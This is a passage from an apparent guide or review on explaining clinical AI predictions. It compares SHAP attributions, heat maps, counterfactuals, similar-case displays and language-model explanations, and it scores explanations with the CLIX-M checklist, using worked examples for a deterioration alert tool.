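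*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* presents LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease at more than 1,000 primary care sites in the United States, as a success. A physician-scientist led the work, the tool had a precise intended use, and the developers tested it at ten varied sites. The paper contrasts this with the Epic sepsis model. But it matched LumineticsCore to its five phases afterwards, and one success that fits a framework is weak evidence for it. Wide adoption also doesn't show that a tool was developed well, because hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic model despite its poor accuracy. A hospital may buy a tool because it comes with the record system, regardless of what its nurses think of the alerts.

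A fairer test would randomly divide the projects in a health system that plans to build many tools. In half of them, developers would agree on a one-page requirement with clinicians before training a model, while the rest would proceed as usual. A year after launch, the health system could compare how often clinicians in each group act on correct alerts and reject wrong ones. It should also count the projects that each group abandoned before building anything, since one benefit of agreeing on requirements early may be finding out that a tool isn't worth building.

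## Deciding whether to show an explanation and which kind

The requirement for the deterioration tool allowed a rapid response nurse 15 minutes per alert but did not specify what the alert should show. The developers could add a chart of the inputs behind the score, a few similar past patients, or nothing. They need a reason for anything they add, because reading it takes time that the nurse could spend with the patient.

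### Whether to explain at all

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods offer false hope in healthcare, and that validation, thorough testing of whether a tool works, matters more. They accepted that explanations can help in studying a model's behaviour across many patients, but objected to relying on them for one patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objection that users often can't tell whether an explanation of a single prediction is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. An explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right, so the clinician has two things to check. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on one of Ghassemi's talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead.

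People who want explanations at the bedside usually argue that clinicians are responsible for their decisions. If a score contradicts a clinician's diagnosis and comes without an explanation, the clinician can't weigh the reasons behind it.

They also argue that explanations expose errors. In a well-known case, a model learned that asthma protects people from severe pneumonia, when in fact patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. This pattern would improve the model's accuracy on the same hospitals' records, but a doctor who saw it would object immediately. Cinà and colleagues add that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before anyone pays for a clinical trial.

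*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on this debate and finds no consensus and no trend over time. It concludes that a tool needs no explanation if a clinician makes the decision and has other information to go on, but it accepts the case against unexplained systems that act alone.

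Doctors already use treatments that nobody can fully explain, such as lithium for mood disorders. Blackman and Veerapen also compare unexplained models to clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. The comparison with lithium is fair, but the one with guidelines is weaker because a guideline panel normally publishes its reasons, and a doctor can check whether they apply to the patient.

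Another argument against explanations is that a doctor with other grounds for choosing a treatment can use an unexplained output as one more piece of evidence, while a doctor without them can't judge the explanation either. This overlooks doctors who know enough to catch a particular mistake. One clinician, interviewed about a tool for detecting a wasting syndrome, wanted to check whether someone had entered the wrong weight. A list of the main inputs would be enough for that.

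Their mathematical argument is that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can't outperform the best overall. That's true, but it applies only to models that people can read directly. A post hoc chart leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged. Hospitals also have to use the best algorithm their developers could find with limited data rather than the best possible one, and it may well be simple. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate alternatives.

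Both sides agree that validation comes first. Validation shows how often a tool is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about this patient. An explanation can help the reader judge that only if they would recognise a bad reason in the time available. Developers usually have the time, and the asthma pattern is the kind of fault they should look for. The rapid response nurse will examine the patient anyway, so developers can leave out the explanation unless it would change what the nurse checks first.

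### Feature attributions

A feature attribution shows which inputs moved a patient's score and by how much. It suits developers, as well as clinicians who know the inputs well. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, compared with over 30 seconds on a decision tree. They were thinking aloud, which probably slowed them down, but they had also watched a training video.

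The person reading an explanation has to understand the model's inputs. Cachexia, the wasting syndrome mentioned above, is a loss of muscle and sometimes fat that can kill people with cancer. Researchers developing a tool to detect it early from scans of lung cancer patients showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany a SHAP list for an imaginary patient. The inputs included torso fat and the iliopsoas, a muscle at the hip. Seven of the 13 thought an explanation was essential, and seven said they were familiar with the inputs. But only two felt able to judge whether the result was valid, and both worked in nuclear medicine. None of the cancer, lung or palliative care doctors felt able to, although they are the ones who would have to explain the result to patients.

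Most of these clinicians couldn't say how much torso fat should worry them, although the term itself has a clear meaning. This weakens one of Cinà and colleagues' replies to Ghassemi. They argue that the trouble with single-patient explanations mostly concerns images, because a pixel means nothing by itself, while an input such as blood glucose has a clear meaning.

Attributions can also mislead people who do know the inputs. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German clinicians, 12 of them cardiologists, about a prototype that predicts when heart failure is about to worsen. One cardiologist said of the SHAP chart, "I'd factor this into medication dosing". As with the lactate example, the chart gave no grounds for changing a dose.

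Two attribution methods can also disagree about the same prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) tested how much this bothers clinicians by interviewing seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, the screen showed the top three factors from each of two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's ordinary alarm, but the second method's list omitted it. For the other patient, both lists included the right sign but ranked it differently.

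Most participants weren't troubled, since they would examine the patient anyway. Some pointed out that doctors often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Six said or implied that they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. Three, however, worried that ambiguous factors would cause confusion.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tolerate such disagreement if the prediction is accurate. But both alerts in the study were correct, and staff on a ward don't know whether an alert is correct when it appears. If a nurse would accept either list, the list isn't helping them spot a false alarm. Repeating the study with some wrong alerts included would be more informative.

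### Heat maps

Heat maps show which part of the image affected the output. They are mainly for radiologists, pathologists and developers. An experienced reader can probably take in a heat map in seconds, but checking the marked area against the scan takes longer.

A heat map shows which part of an image the model responded to, but not what it responded to there. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a kidney. The radiologist sees a kidney, but the model may have responded to an unrelated pattern in the same place. Heat maps are therefore better at exposing errors than at confirming good reasoning. If the map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray, something is wrong, but even when it highlights the tumour, the model might be relying on the wrong feature of it.

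The maps can also be inaccurate. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reported in 2022 that the maps were worse than clinicians at locating disease. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, lists instability, disagreement between methods and limited faithfulness among the failings of current explanations. A team can check for instability by making a trivial change to the image, such as adjusting its brightness slightly. If the map moves but the prediction stays the same, clinicians shouldn't rely on the map.

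### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to give another result. This is useful to a developer testing how a model responds, and it can also help a clinician who doubts a measurement. If the alert would not have fired with a slightly lower heart rate, the clinician has reason to take the pulse again.

Clinicians are likely to mistake an explanation of a model's output for guidance on what to change to help the patient. A model that has learned only correlations can't provide that guidance.

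Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with heart failure, and half of them are retaining too much fluid. The extra fluid dilutes the blood, which lowers the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The haemoglobin concentration itself has no effect on whether a patient gets worse, but 80% of the patients with excess fluid do, compared with 20% of the others.

| | Low haemoglobin | Normal haemoglobin |
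|---|---|---|
| Excess fluid | 90 patients, 72 get worse | 10 patients, 8 get worse |
| No excess fluid | 10 patients, 2 get worse | 90 patients, 18 get worse |
| Total | 100 patients, 74 get worse | 100 patients, 26 get worse |

A model that uses only haemoglobin will correctly predict a 74% risk for patients with a low level and 26% for those with a normal one. Its counterfactual explanation for a patient with a low level is that the risk would be 26% if haemoglobin were normal. This describes the model accurately, but if doctors gave all 100 patients with low haemoglobin a blood transfusion, 90 would still have too much fluid and 74 would still get worse. The actual outcome could be even worse, because a transfusion adds fluid.

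The model estimates $P(\text{worse}\mid\text{haemoglobin is normal})$, which describes people who already have normal levels. The doctor needs $P(\text{worse}\mid do(\text{haemoglobin is normal}))$, where "do" means someone intervenes to make it normal. The two differ here because fluid affects both haemoglobin and the outcome. Limiting counterfactuals to inputs doctors can change wouldn't help, since doctors can raise haemoglobin. The developers need a causal model or a trial of the treatment.

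Clinicians in the heart failure study ran into this problem. One cardiologist said the counterfactuals showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Another warned that they might lead someone to wrongly give a transfusion to raise haemoglobin, and objected to a sodium level of 155, calling it incompatible with life.

Counterfactuals were also harder to read than the SHAP chart. Six of the 15 participants mistook the table's three rows, which showed separate scenarios, for one patient's results over time. Seven complained that the table was dense or slow to read. Teams that show counterfactuals should label them as tests of the model and leave out impossible values.

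### Similar past patients and published evidence

A screen can show what happened to comparable patients instead of describing the model. The Toronto doctors thought such examples could help with a difficult diagnosis but didn't want them when they were in a hurry. Reading even three short case summaries is likely to take a few minutes.

Showing a clinician similar past patients requires someone to define "similar", and software can compare only what is in the record. Two patients with matching blood tests may differ in a way that any nurse would notice. Past outcomes also depend on past treatment, so for a patient with asthma and pneumonia, the software would show reassuring outcomes from people who had all been in intensive care. It is also easy to read too much into small numbers. If three of ten similar patients developed sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from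 about 7% to 65%.

Clinicians can use published evidence to check whether the advice agrees with existing medical knowledge. This is useful when they have to justify a decision or are working outside a familiar specialty. Doctors in Toronto and Bangladesh asked for this kind of support. A one-line summary of a guideline takes seconds to read, but checking that the underlying study included patients like the one being treated takes much longer.

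A citation can justify a model's advice even if it played no part in how the model produced that advice. The AI Clinician, for example, learned from hospital records, so a paper about fluids in sepsis would not explain why it recommended them. The main danger is that a sound study may not apply to the patient. A trial in otherwise healthy adults is weak support for treating an 85-year-old with kidney failure, but on the screen its citation looks the same as one for a trial in similar patients.

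### Text from a language model

A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. This makes it attractive for almost any reader, and a 100-word paragraph takes only about half a minute to read. However, the explanation may not give the actual reason for the recommendation, even though it appears to.

These models produce text one piece at a time, each time predicting what should come next. When a doctor asks for reasons after a diagnosis, the model predicts text that would plausibly follow the diagnosis and the question. That text need not describe the calculation that produced the diagnosis. Reasons written before the diagnosis can influence it, because the model predicts the diagnosis partly from them. But the model can still rely on information in the patient record that the reasons leave out.

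Suppose a referral letter mentions that the family doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The hospital's model suggests a clot and gives the patient's breathlessness and fast pulse as its reasons. A developer can delete the sentence about the family doctor's suspicion and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, the sentence influenced it, and the stated reasons were plausible but incomplete.

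An explanation written by a language model is more useful when it links each claim to a line in the patient's record or a passage in a guideline. The doctor can then check the facts, even without knowing whether the model based its answer on them. It helps to present the explanation as an argument for the diagnosis, which the doctor can judge on its merits, rather than as the model's reasoning.

### What clinicians liked

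Clinicians who compare explanations tend to choose SHAP. In the heart failure study, 12 of 15 ranked it first, two chose a short rule and one chose counterfactuals. They liked the coloured bars, which gave them a quick overview, though seven were unsure at some point what the values meant. They found the rule quick to read but not very informative. It used two blood results to put the patient's risk between 67% and 100%, and one doctor said, "I don't need the AI to restate it."

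The SHAP explanation was a bar chart, the counterfactuals were a table of numbers and the rule was text, so participants may have preferred SHAP for its format rather than its method. They also saw explanations for only one patient, and two cardiologists had already checked that these were plausible. Ten participants said the SHAP chart matched their own judgement, so they may have liked it partly because it agreed with them. They might have liked the chart less if it had looked odd and the prediction had been wrong.

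Preferences vary by specialty too. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors in Pavia judged predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed hospitalization. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases, compared with 44% for the emergency doctors, who chose a decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts they already had in their heads.

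The same study shows why doctors' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. Each doctor judged ten predictions, five of which were wrong, and on average they agreed with 86%. Across all 100 judgements, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, even if they accepted all 50 correct ones. The skeptics did no better, agreeing 90% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the explanations misled them. Every doctor saw three explanations per case, so nobody judged a prediction without one. The correct predictions came first, which may have built trust, and the wrong ones seem to have involved harder cases. "Wrong" also meant only that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. But a team that had asked these doctors only which chart they liked would have chosen SHAP and missed the problem. Finding out whether a chart helps requires an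 experiment that compares decisions made with and without it.

Preferences are still useful for deciding how much to show. Eight of the heart failure participants wanted a combination of explanations, generally with SHAP on the first screen and more detail on request. Half of the Australian clinicians asked for explanations to be simple, brief and optional. However, optional detail may not help a clinician who is confident but wrong, because they would see no reason to open it.

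### Supporting the clinician's own reasoning

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object to the usual practice of having software give a conclusion and then an explanation to justify it. They think this discourages clinicians from working through the case themselves. It may also reinforce two common causes of misdiagnosis: sticking to a first impression and settling on an answer before looking at all the evidence.

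They would rather have software help with the steps of a decision. One technique is cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement and prompts the clinician to consider what that judgement leaves out. For example, a doctor might enter "pneumonia" as the likely diagnosis, and the screen would list the findings that don't fit and a test that could distinguish pneumonia from heart failure. Software could also help clinicians test competing hypotheses, or project how a patient might do in different circumstances.

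Sokol and colleagues point out that a patient who is recovering and one who is getting worse can have identical measurements at a given moment. A model that uses only those measurements will give both patients the same score. A display of how each patient has changed would show the difference, and ten of the 14 Australian clinicians requested this kind of information.

Projections need the same care as counterfactuals. A correlational model can reasonably project a patient's risk for each possible result of a pending test, because learning the result doesn't change the patient. Projecting outcomes with and without antibiotics, however, is a causal question. Sokol and colleagues suggest both kinds of projection, but the first is much easier to do safely.

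Their proposal appears in a perspective article that reports no experiment, so its benefits are speculative. Prompts take time and could become more alerts for clinicians to dismiss. The clinicians who tried the sepsis adviser also found cases harder when they had to compare five treatments. The extra effort may be worthwhile for a puzzling diagnosis, but it would be a poor use of the rapid response nurse's 15 minutes.

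### Showing how the system did on similar cases

A clinician deciding whether to follow an alert may care less about the model's reasons than about how often it is right in cases like this, which an overall accuracy figure is too general to show. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) discusses a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions. Showing its performance on similar past cases improved them, especially when the system was confident but wrong, although participants did not report understanding the system any better.

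Unlike a display of similar patients, this one counts the system's successes and failures and leaves out the case histories. The deterioration tool could show these counts in one line. Suppose that over the past year, 20 of its 60 alerts for patients with lung disease were correct, but only 3 of 60 for patients recovering from surgery. If one patient from each group triggered an alert at the same time, the counts would give the nurse a good reason to see the lung patient first, which a list of inputs would not.

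The groups have to be large enough to compare. The 95% confidence intervals for those two rates are about 22% to 47% and 1% to 14%, so the difference is probably real. With only six alerts in each group, it could easily be due to chance. Patients with rare conditions will have the fewest comparable cases, and they are often the patients for whom a clinician most needs this information. When there are too few cases to judge, the screen should display that, much as the San Diego sepsis tool returns "indeterminate" for unfamiliar data.

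The counts should come from a silent run, as in the test of the requirement. It is not yet known whether busy clinicians would use such a line as well as the study's participants did. The line still seems a better thing to try first than another chart of inputs, because it takes seconds to read and bears directly on whether to follow the alert.

### Matching the display to the situation

The table is for tools that have already passed validation. The recommendations are judgements based on the strengths and faults above, and a team should test its choice before relying on it.

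| Situation | What to show | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse will examine the patient whatever the reason for the alert | Recent vital signs and how they have changed; no explanation of the model | Add reasons only if they change what the nurse checks first |
| A clinician suspects a data error | The few inputs that most affected the score, with times and normal ranges | The reader must know what the inputs mean |
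| A clinician can't tell whether to believe this alert | The system's record on similar cases, with the number of cases | Small groups and a poor definition of "similar" |
| A doctor is choosing a treatment | Guidelines and trial results for comparable patients | Leave out counterfactuals unless a causal model supports them |
| A radiologist is checking a finding on a scan | A heat map that the radiologist can switch off | The right location doesn't confirm the right reason |
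| A doctor has a puzzling case and time to think | Findings that don't fit the leading diagnosis, or similar past patients with their treatments | Too many prompts; outcomes that depended on past treatment |
| A language model has drafted the advice | Links from each claim to the record or a guideline | The stated reasons may not have produced the answer |
| A developer is looking for faults | Attributions from more than one method, counterfactuals, and patterns over many patients | Ask a clinician whether an odd pattern is medically possible |
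| The tool would act without a clinician | A model that people can read directly | If none is accurate enough, keep a clinician in charge of the decision |

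## Scoring explanations with a checklist that both groups share

After choosing what to show, a team has to check whether its explanations are good. Developers and clinicians tend to check different things, and few projects include both kinds of check. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) reviewed 102 papers that applied explanation methods to medical images. In 35% of them, the researchers tested the explanations by computation alone, in 8% they asked physicians, and in 5% they did both.

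*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist that includes both kinds of check. It is meant for people who build, test or review the explanations in a decision-support tool, and it covers only those explanations, unlike the reporting rules for live trials.

### Where the items came from

The checklist draws partly on interviews with 14 Australian intensive care clinicians, which Rahman and colleagues later published. The team added ideas from recent papers on explainable AI found through PubMed, a database of medical research. It then arranged the items to match the EQUATOR Network's guidelines for reporting health research.

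The interviews clearly influenced the CLIX-M checklist. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, and one checklist item covers this agreement. A senior nurse pointed out that staff already know long hospital stays bring complications, and CLIX-M uses length of stay as its example of a factor that predicts deterioration but that clinicians can't act on.

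Fourteen people from one specialty in one country is a narrow base for a general checklist. The interviews also included no developers, although several of the checklist's authors have built prediction models.

### The 14 items

| Category | Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Purpose | What the explanations are for |
| Clinical attributes | 2. Domain relevance | Whether the factors matter for this clinical task |
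| | 3. Reasonableness | Whether the explanation fits medical knowledge and clinicians' reasoning |
| | 4. Actionability | Whether it helps someone decide what to do |
| Decision attributes | 5. Correctness | How often explanations match a known right answer |
| | 6. Confidence | How certain the explanations are |
| | 7. Consistency | Whether they change with the method, the model or its settings |
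| | 8. Robustness | How the team combined several methods, if it did |
| | 9. Causal validity | Whether the explanations show causes or only correlations |
| Model attributes | 10. Narrative reasoning | How explanations relate to the course of a patient's illness |
| | 11. Bias and fairness | What the explanations reveal about unfair treatment of groups |
| | 12. Troubleshooting | How the main factors differ between right and wrong predictions |
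| | 13. Interpretation | What the findings mean, given earlier research |
| | 14. Limitations | What the explanations can't do |

Clinicians assess the clinical attributes, and developers assess the decision and model attributes. Interface designers can use the results to plan the screen, and regulators can use them for audits. Nobody is assigned to write the statement of purpose, but developers and clinicians should write it together because the other items depend on it. For instance, the clinical items may not matter if the explanations are only for finding faults in the model.

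The work also doesn't divide cleanly between developers and clinicians. A developer can't judge causal validity without knowing what causes what in the disease, and needs a clinician's help to relate an explanation to the course of an illness.

Each clinical attribute has a four-point scale. Relevance runs from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant" and reasonableness from "very incoherent" to "very coherent". The points for actionability are "not actionable", "slightly actionable", "actionable" and "highly actionable". Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the three ratings, since an explanation can be coherent but useless.

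Some of the checklist's wording needs tidying before anyone uses it. The summary table's instruction for domain relevance is about actionability, and reasonableness is called "coherence" in the main text. A team should write one plain question for each scale, or its clinicians may rate different things.

### Two explanations of one alert

In a hypothetical example, the deterioration tool raises an alert for a patient, and the developers apply two attribution methods to the same model and prediction.

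| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respiratory rate | Oxygen flow |
| 2 | Oxygen flow | Respiratory rate |
| 3 | Length of stay | Systolic pressure |
| 4 | Systolic pressure | Temperature |
| 5 | Lactate | Lactate |

CLIX-M suggests several measures for the consistency item. One is feature agreement, the share of the top factors that appear in both lists. Here the lists share four of five, so feature agreement is 0.8.

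Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the same factors, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The developers rank the four shared factors from 1 to 4 within each list and take the difference *d* between each factor's two ranks. Respiratory rate and oxygen flow swap places, so each has a difference of one. The other two factors have none. With *n* = 4,

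$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8$$

Sign agreement measures whether the methods also agree on the direction of each effect. Suppose both show respiratory rate, oxygen flow and lactate raising this patient's risk, but systolic pressure raises it in A and lowers it in B. Three of the five factors in each list are then shared and have the same sign, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Dividing by the four shared factors instead would give 0.75. Published definitions can be read either way, so the team should say which denominator it used.

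It is easy to read too much into all three numbers. Four factors can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a result this good one time in six. The correlation also leaves out length of stay and temperature, the factors on which the methods disagree most. If each method ranked its missing factor sixth, the correlation over all six would be only 0.54. The feature agreement expected by chance depends on how many inputs the model has. Two random lists of five would share about three factors if the model had eight inputs, but hardly any if it had 100.

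Agreement on real data can be much lower. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of models that predicted patient deterioration in an Australian hospital. They used SHAP on a set of decision trees, and both SHAP and a second method on a neural network. For correct predictions, all the explanations agreed on the most important factor 84% of the time, on the top two, in either order, 20% of the time, and on the top three less than 3% of the time. For models that predicted children's readmission to hospital, the explanations agreed on the top factor only 55% of the time.

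Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since two different models may rely on different inputs. Even two methods applied to the same model can give different results that are both correct, because they measure different things, as the conditional and interventional versions of Shapley values do. Still, the figures suggest that a list of three factors on a ward screen depends heavily on choices the nurse never sees.

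Clinicians may not mind every disagreement between explanations. Respiratory rate and oxygen flow both describe how a patient is breathing, so swapping their ranks would hardly change what a nurse does. The 2023 benchmark therefore left out a measure that counts how many factors have exactly the same rank in two explanations. A reversed sign is more serious, because a nurse who reads that a patient's blood pressure is protective may stop worrying about it.

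### Five ratings, and what to change

Five clinicians then rate the actionability of A's explanation as 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The median is 2, "slightly actionable", and the ratings range from 1 to 3. Two of the five found it actionable, and nobody found it highly actionable. The team should report the median, range and counts but leave out the mean of 2.2, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3.

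It is normal for doctors to rate the same explanation differently. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, pairs of doctors rated the same explanations for understandability and actionability. The researchers measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. No pair reached 0.4 for any of the three methods.

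Five ratings are therefore an unreliable basis for a decision. If 20% of the hospital's clinicians would give a 1, 40% a 2 and 40% a 3, another random panel of five would have a median of 3 about a third of the time. The team needs more raters and many more alerts, including false ones.

Still, the results already point to several changes:

- **Length of stay should leave the main list.** Nobody can act on it. CLIX-M recommends showing only highly relevant, actionable factors, with others as optional context.
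- **The developers should find out why the signs for systolic pressure differ.** They can raise and lower the pressure in the model's input and watch the score. Until they know, the screen should show the pressure itself without claiming that it raises or lowers the risk.
- **Respiratory rate and oxygen flow could share one line about breathing**, with a small chart of the past day. A nurse can do more with a trend than with two contribution scores.
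- **Someone should ask the raters for their reasons.** If the list wouldn't change what they do, the team should consider leaving it out.

The first change would make the explanation look more sensible but describe the model less accurately, a drawback that the checklist doesn't discuss. In the 2023 benchmark, an administrative factor such as length of stay was the main contributor in 37% of the tree model's correct predictions, according to SHAP. If the screen hid that factor, the nurse would see a list of vital signs and assume that they had caused the alert. The developers could add a short note that length of stay also raised the score, or retrain the model without it and measure how much accuracy is lost.

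The team can also improve the plausibility ratings by hiding the prediction, because a reader who knows that the score is high will look for reasons to agree with it. *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* describes a review in which three experts independently judged the ten main factors for each patient, without knowing which model had produced the list or how high the predicted risk was. A factor counted as plausible if at least two of the three accepted it. Clinicians rating actionability do need to see the alert, because they have to say whether the explanation would help them respond.

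### When the more plausible explanation is the wrong one

Clinicians can give the wrong explanation a higher rating. For the model that relies on which ward ordered a test, one method might attribute an alert to fever and high lactate, while another attributes it to the ward. Clinicians would probably rate the first explanation "very coherent" and the second "very incoherent". But suppose changing the ward in the model's input moves the risk from 0.70 to 0.30, while changing the temperature and lactate moves it by only 0.02. The second explanation is then the faithful one, and it reveals a serious fault in the model.

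CLIX-M gives the team little protection against this mistake, because none of its 14 items explicitly requires a test of faithfulness. Consistency measures whether explanations agree, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Correctness compares explanations with a known right answer, which is usually about the patient, not the model. The checklist also treats trust as a benefit in itself (explanations that match clinicians' reasoning "boost trust"), but trust helps only when the tool is trustworthy.

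This preference for agreement is common. *MRxaI* (2023), a comparison of methods for explaining image classifiers, explicitly assumes that an explanation is better the closer it is to a clinician's own. This is partly for a practical reason: clinicians have little time, and once they have outlined the diseased area on a set of scans, developers can score any number of heat maps against the outlines. But *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, scores plausibility and faithfulness separately, because a heat map can miss the tumour completely and still correctly describe a flawed classifier.

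Plausibility ratings catch some technical faults. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* describes a program that explained a model by multiplying each raw measurement by the weight the model gave it, when it should have multiplied the measurement's difference from a typical value by that weight. As a result, it reported that sodium raised the risk for almost every patient, even those with normal sodium. A consistency score would not have caught the error, because the explanations were perfectly consistent, but a doctor might well have noticed it.

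A low rating for reasonableness doesn't show what has gone wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* cites Stenwig and colleagues, who compared models that predict death in intensive care. The most important factors often differed between models and departed from accepted medical theory. The explanations might have been unfaithful, or the models might have learned something false. An implausible factor might even be a real discovery, as the Zurich doctor suggested about creatinine. A team needs both scores to decide what to do.

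| | Clinicians find it plausible | Clinicians find it implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **It describes the model faithfully** | Show it if it helps with the decision | Look for a fault in the model, then test the pattern on another hospital's patients |
| **It does not** | Don't show it, however much clinicians like it | Replace the explanation method |

Developers have many technical tests to choose from, and the difficulty is agreeing on a few. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) found more than 400 measures of explanation quality in 362 sources and condensed them into 41. For a model with a modest number of inputs, a reasonable first test is to change the factors an explanation ranks highest, then change the same number of low-ranked ones, and check that the model's score moves more in the first case.

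### Few right answers and no pass marks

For the correctness item, developers are supposed to compare explanations with the truth, as they do with predictions when measuring a model's accuracy. A hospital's records normally show whether a patient deteriorated, but not the correct explanation for a prediction.

The 2023 benchmark tested explanations against a hospital warning system's records of which measurement, such as a low oxygen level, had set off each alarm. For each correct prediction, the researchers checked whether the explanation's top factor matched the measurement that later triggered the first alarm. Such records are rare, and the researchers had to leave the readmission models out of this test because no comparable record existed for them.

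The substitute is useful but imperfect because it shows what happened to the patient, not what the model relied on. Suppose a model correctly predicts an alarm from a patient's fast breathing, but the alarm is for low blood pressure. An explanation that lists breathing would be faithful but scored as incorrect. A high score means that the explanations predict the kind of problem the patient will have. That may be more useful to a nurse than faithfulness, but it should be given a different name.

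The confidence item has a similar gap. CLIX-M suggests drawing repeated samples of the data, or training the model several times, and seeing how much the overall importance of each factor varies. Developers can then see whether respiratory rate reliably matters across all patients, but a nurse still can't judge how much to trust the list for a particular patient.

CLIX-M also sets no pass marks. It lets the threshold for calling an explanation relevant, reasonable or actionable depend on the purpose, which is fair, since a chart for developers doesn't have to be actionable at the bedside. But a team should set the marks beforehand, as part of the requirements, because once it has seen its results it can always find a reason why 0.8, or a median of 2, is good enough. For the deterioration tool, the group might require at least 80% of actionability ratings to be 3 or 4, and allow no factor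 to appear with a direction until the developers have tested it. Method A's explanation would fail both requirements.

### How other frameworks handle the same problem

In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) propose five criteria for explanations. An explanation should be understandable, clinically relevant, truthful, informatively plausible and quick to compute. "Truthful" means faithful to the model. "Informatively plausible" means that how plausible a clinician finds the explanation should help them judge whether the prediction is right.

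This is a better goal than plausibility alone, and a team can test it by having clinicians rate explanations of correct and incorrect predictions without telling them which are which. If 80% of the correct predictions and 75% of the incorrect ones get a 3 or 4 for reasonableness, the ratings barely help clinicians spot errors. If only 30% of the incorrect ones score that high, a strange explanation is a useful warning that the prediction may be wrong.

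Jin and colleagues tested 16 common heat-map methods against these criteria and judged all of them unfit for clinical use because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. The tests involved grading brain tumours and identifying knee lesions, according to *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, a systematic review. Brankovic and colleagues describe these guidelines as limited to imaging and focused only on clinical attributes. They are right about imaging, but the guidelines also cover truthfulness and computing time, which are technical. Truthfulness is the criterion CLIX-M most lacks, and a team using CLIX-M could borrow it along with the test of informative plausibility.

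Wysocki and colleagues (2023) offer a pragmatic framework in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*. They studied how explanations affected healthcare professionals working through clinical cases, whereas CLIX-M mostly scores the explanations themselves. The professionals were generally positive about explanations, but for a sizeable group the explanations reinforced existing beliefs, encouraged over-reliance on the model or took extra effort. Explanations also had benefits, particularly in ambiguous cases and for less experienced staff. A four-point rating would miss much of this, since people may well rate an explanation "very coherent" when it has just confirmed their mistaken belief.

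*Clinical XAI*, a tutorial by the Oxford researchers Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), reviews 97 studies and finds that only a minority involved clinicians in validation. It groups tests of explanations into three tiers. As a minimum, Mesinovic and Zhu want every team to check its explanations against medical knowledge and have experts review them. The second tier measures the effect on decisions, including accuracy, time and confidence. The third looks at how people use the tool in their daily work and what happens to patients.

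The tiers show how far a team has got, which CLIX-M's list of 14 items does not. A team could complete all of CLIX-M without measuring any decisions, because its actionability item records whether clinicians think an explanation would help, not whether it did. But the minimum tier is based on agreement with existing knowledge and experts, so a persuasive but unfaithful explanation could pass it, just as it could pass CLIX-M's clinical items.

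*Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* summarises a medical imaging framework by Savage and colleagues, in which explanations should pass basic checks of technical robustness before developers match them to the clinical task and the user. One such check compares heat maps from a trained network with heat maps from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the two sets look much the same, the maps can't be a good account of what the trained network learned. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* reports that this can happen.

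Starting with the technical checks seems right, because they take a developer perhaps a few days and no clinicians' time, and there is little point in asking five doctors to rate an explanation that doesn't describe the model.

### Who has used CLIX-M

Two research teams published applications of the checklist in 2026, and both assessed their own work.

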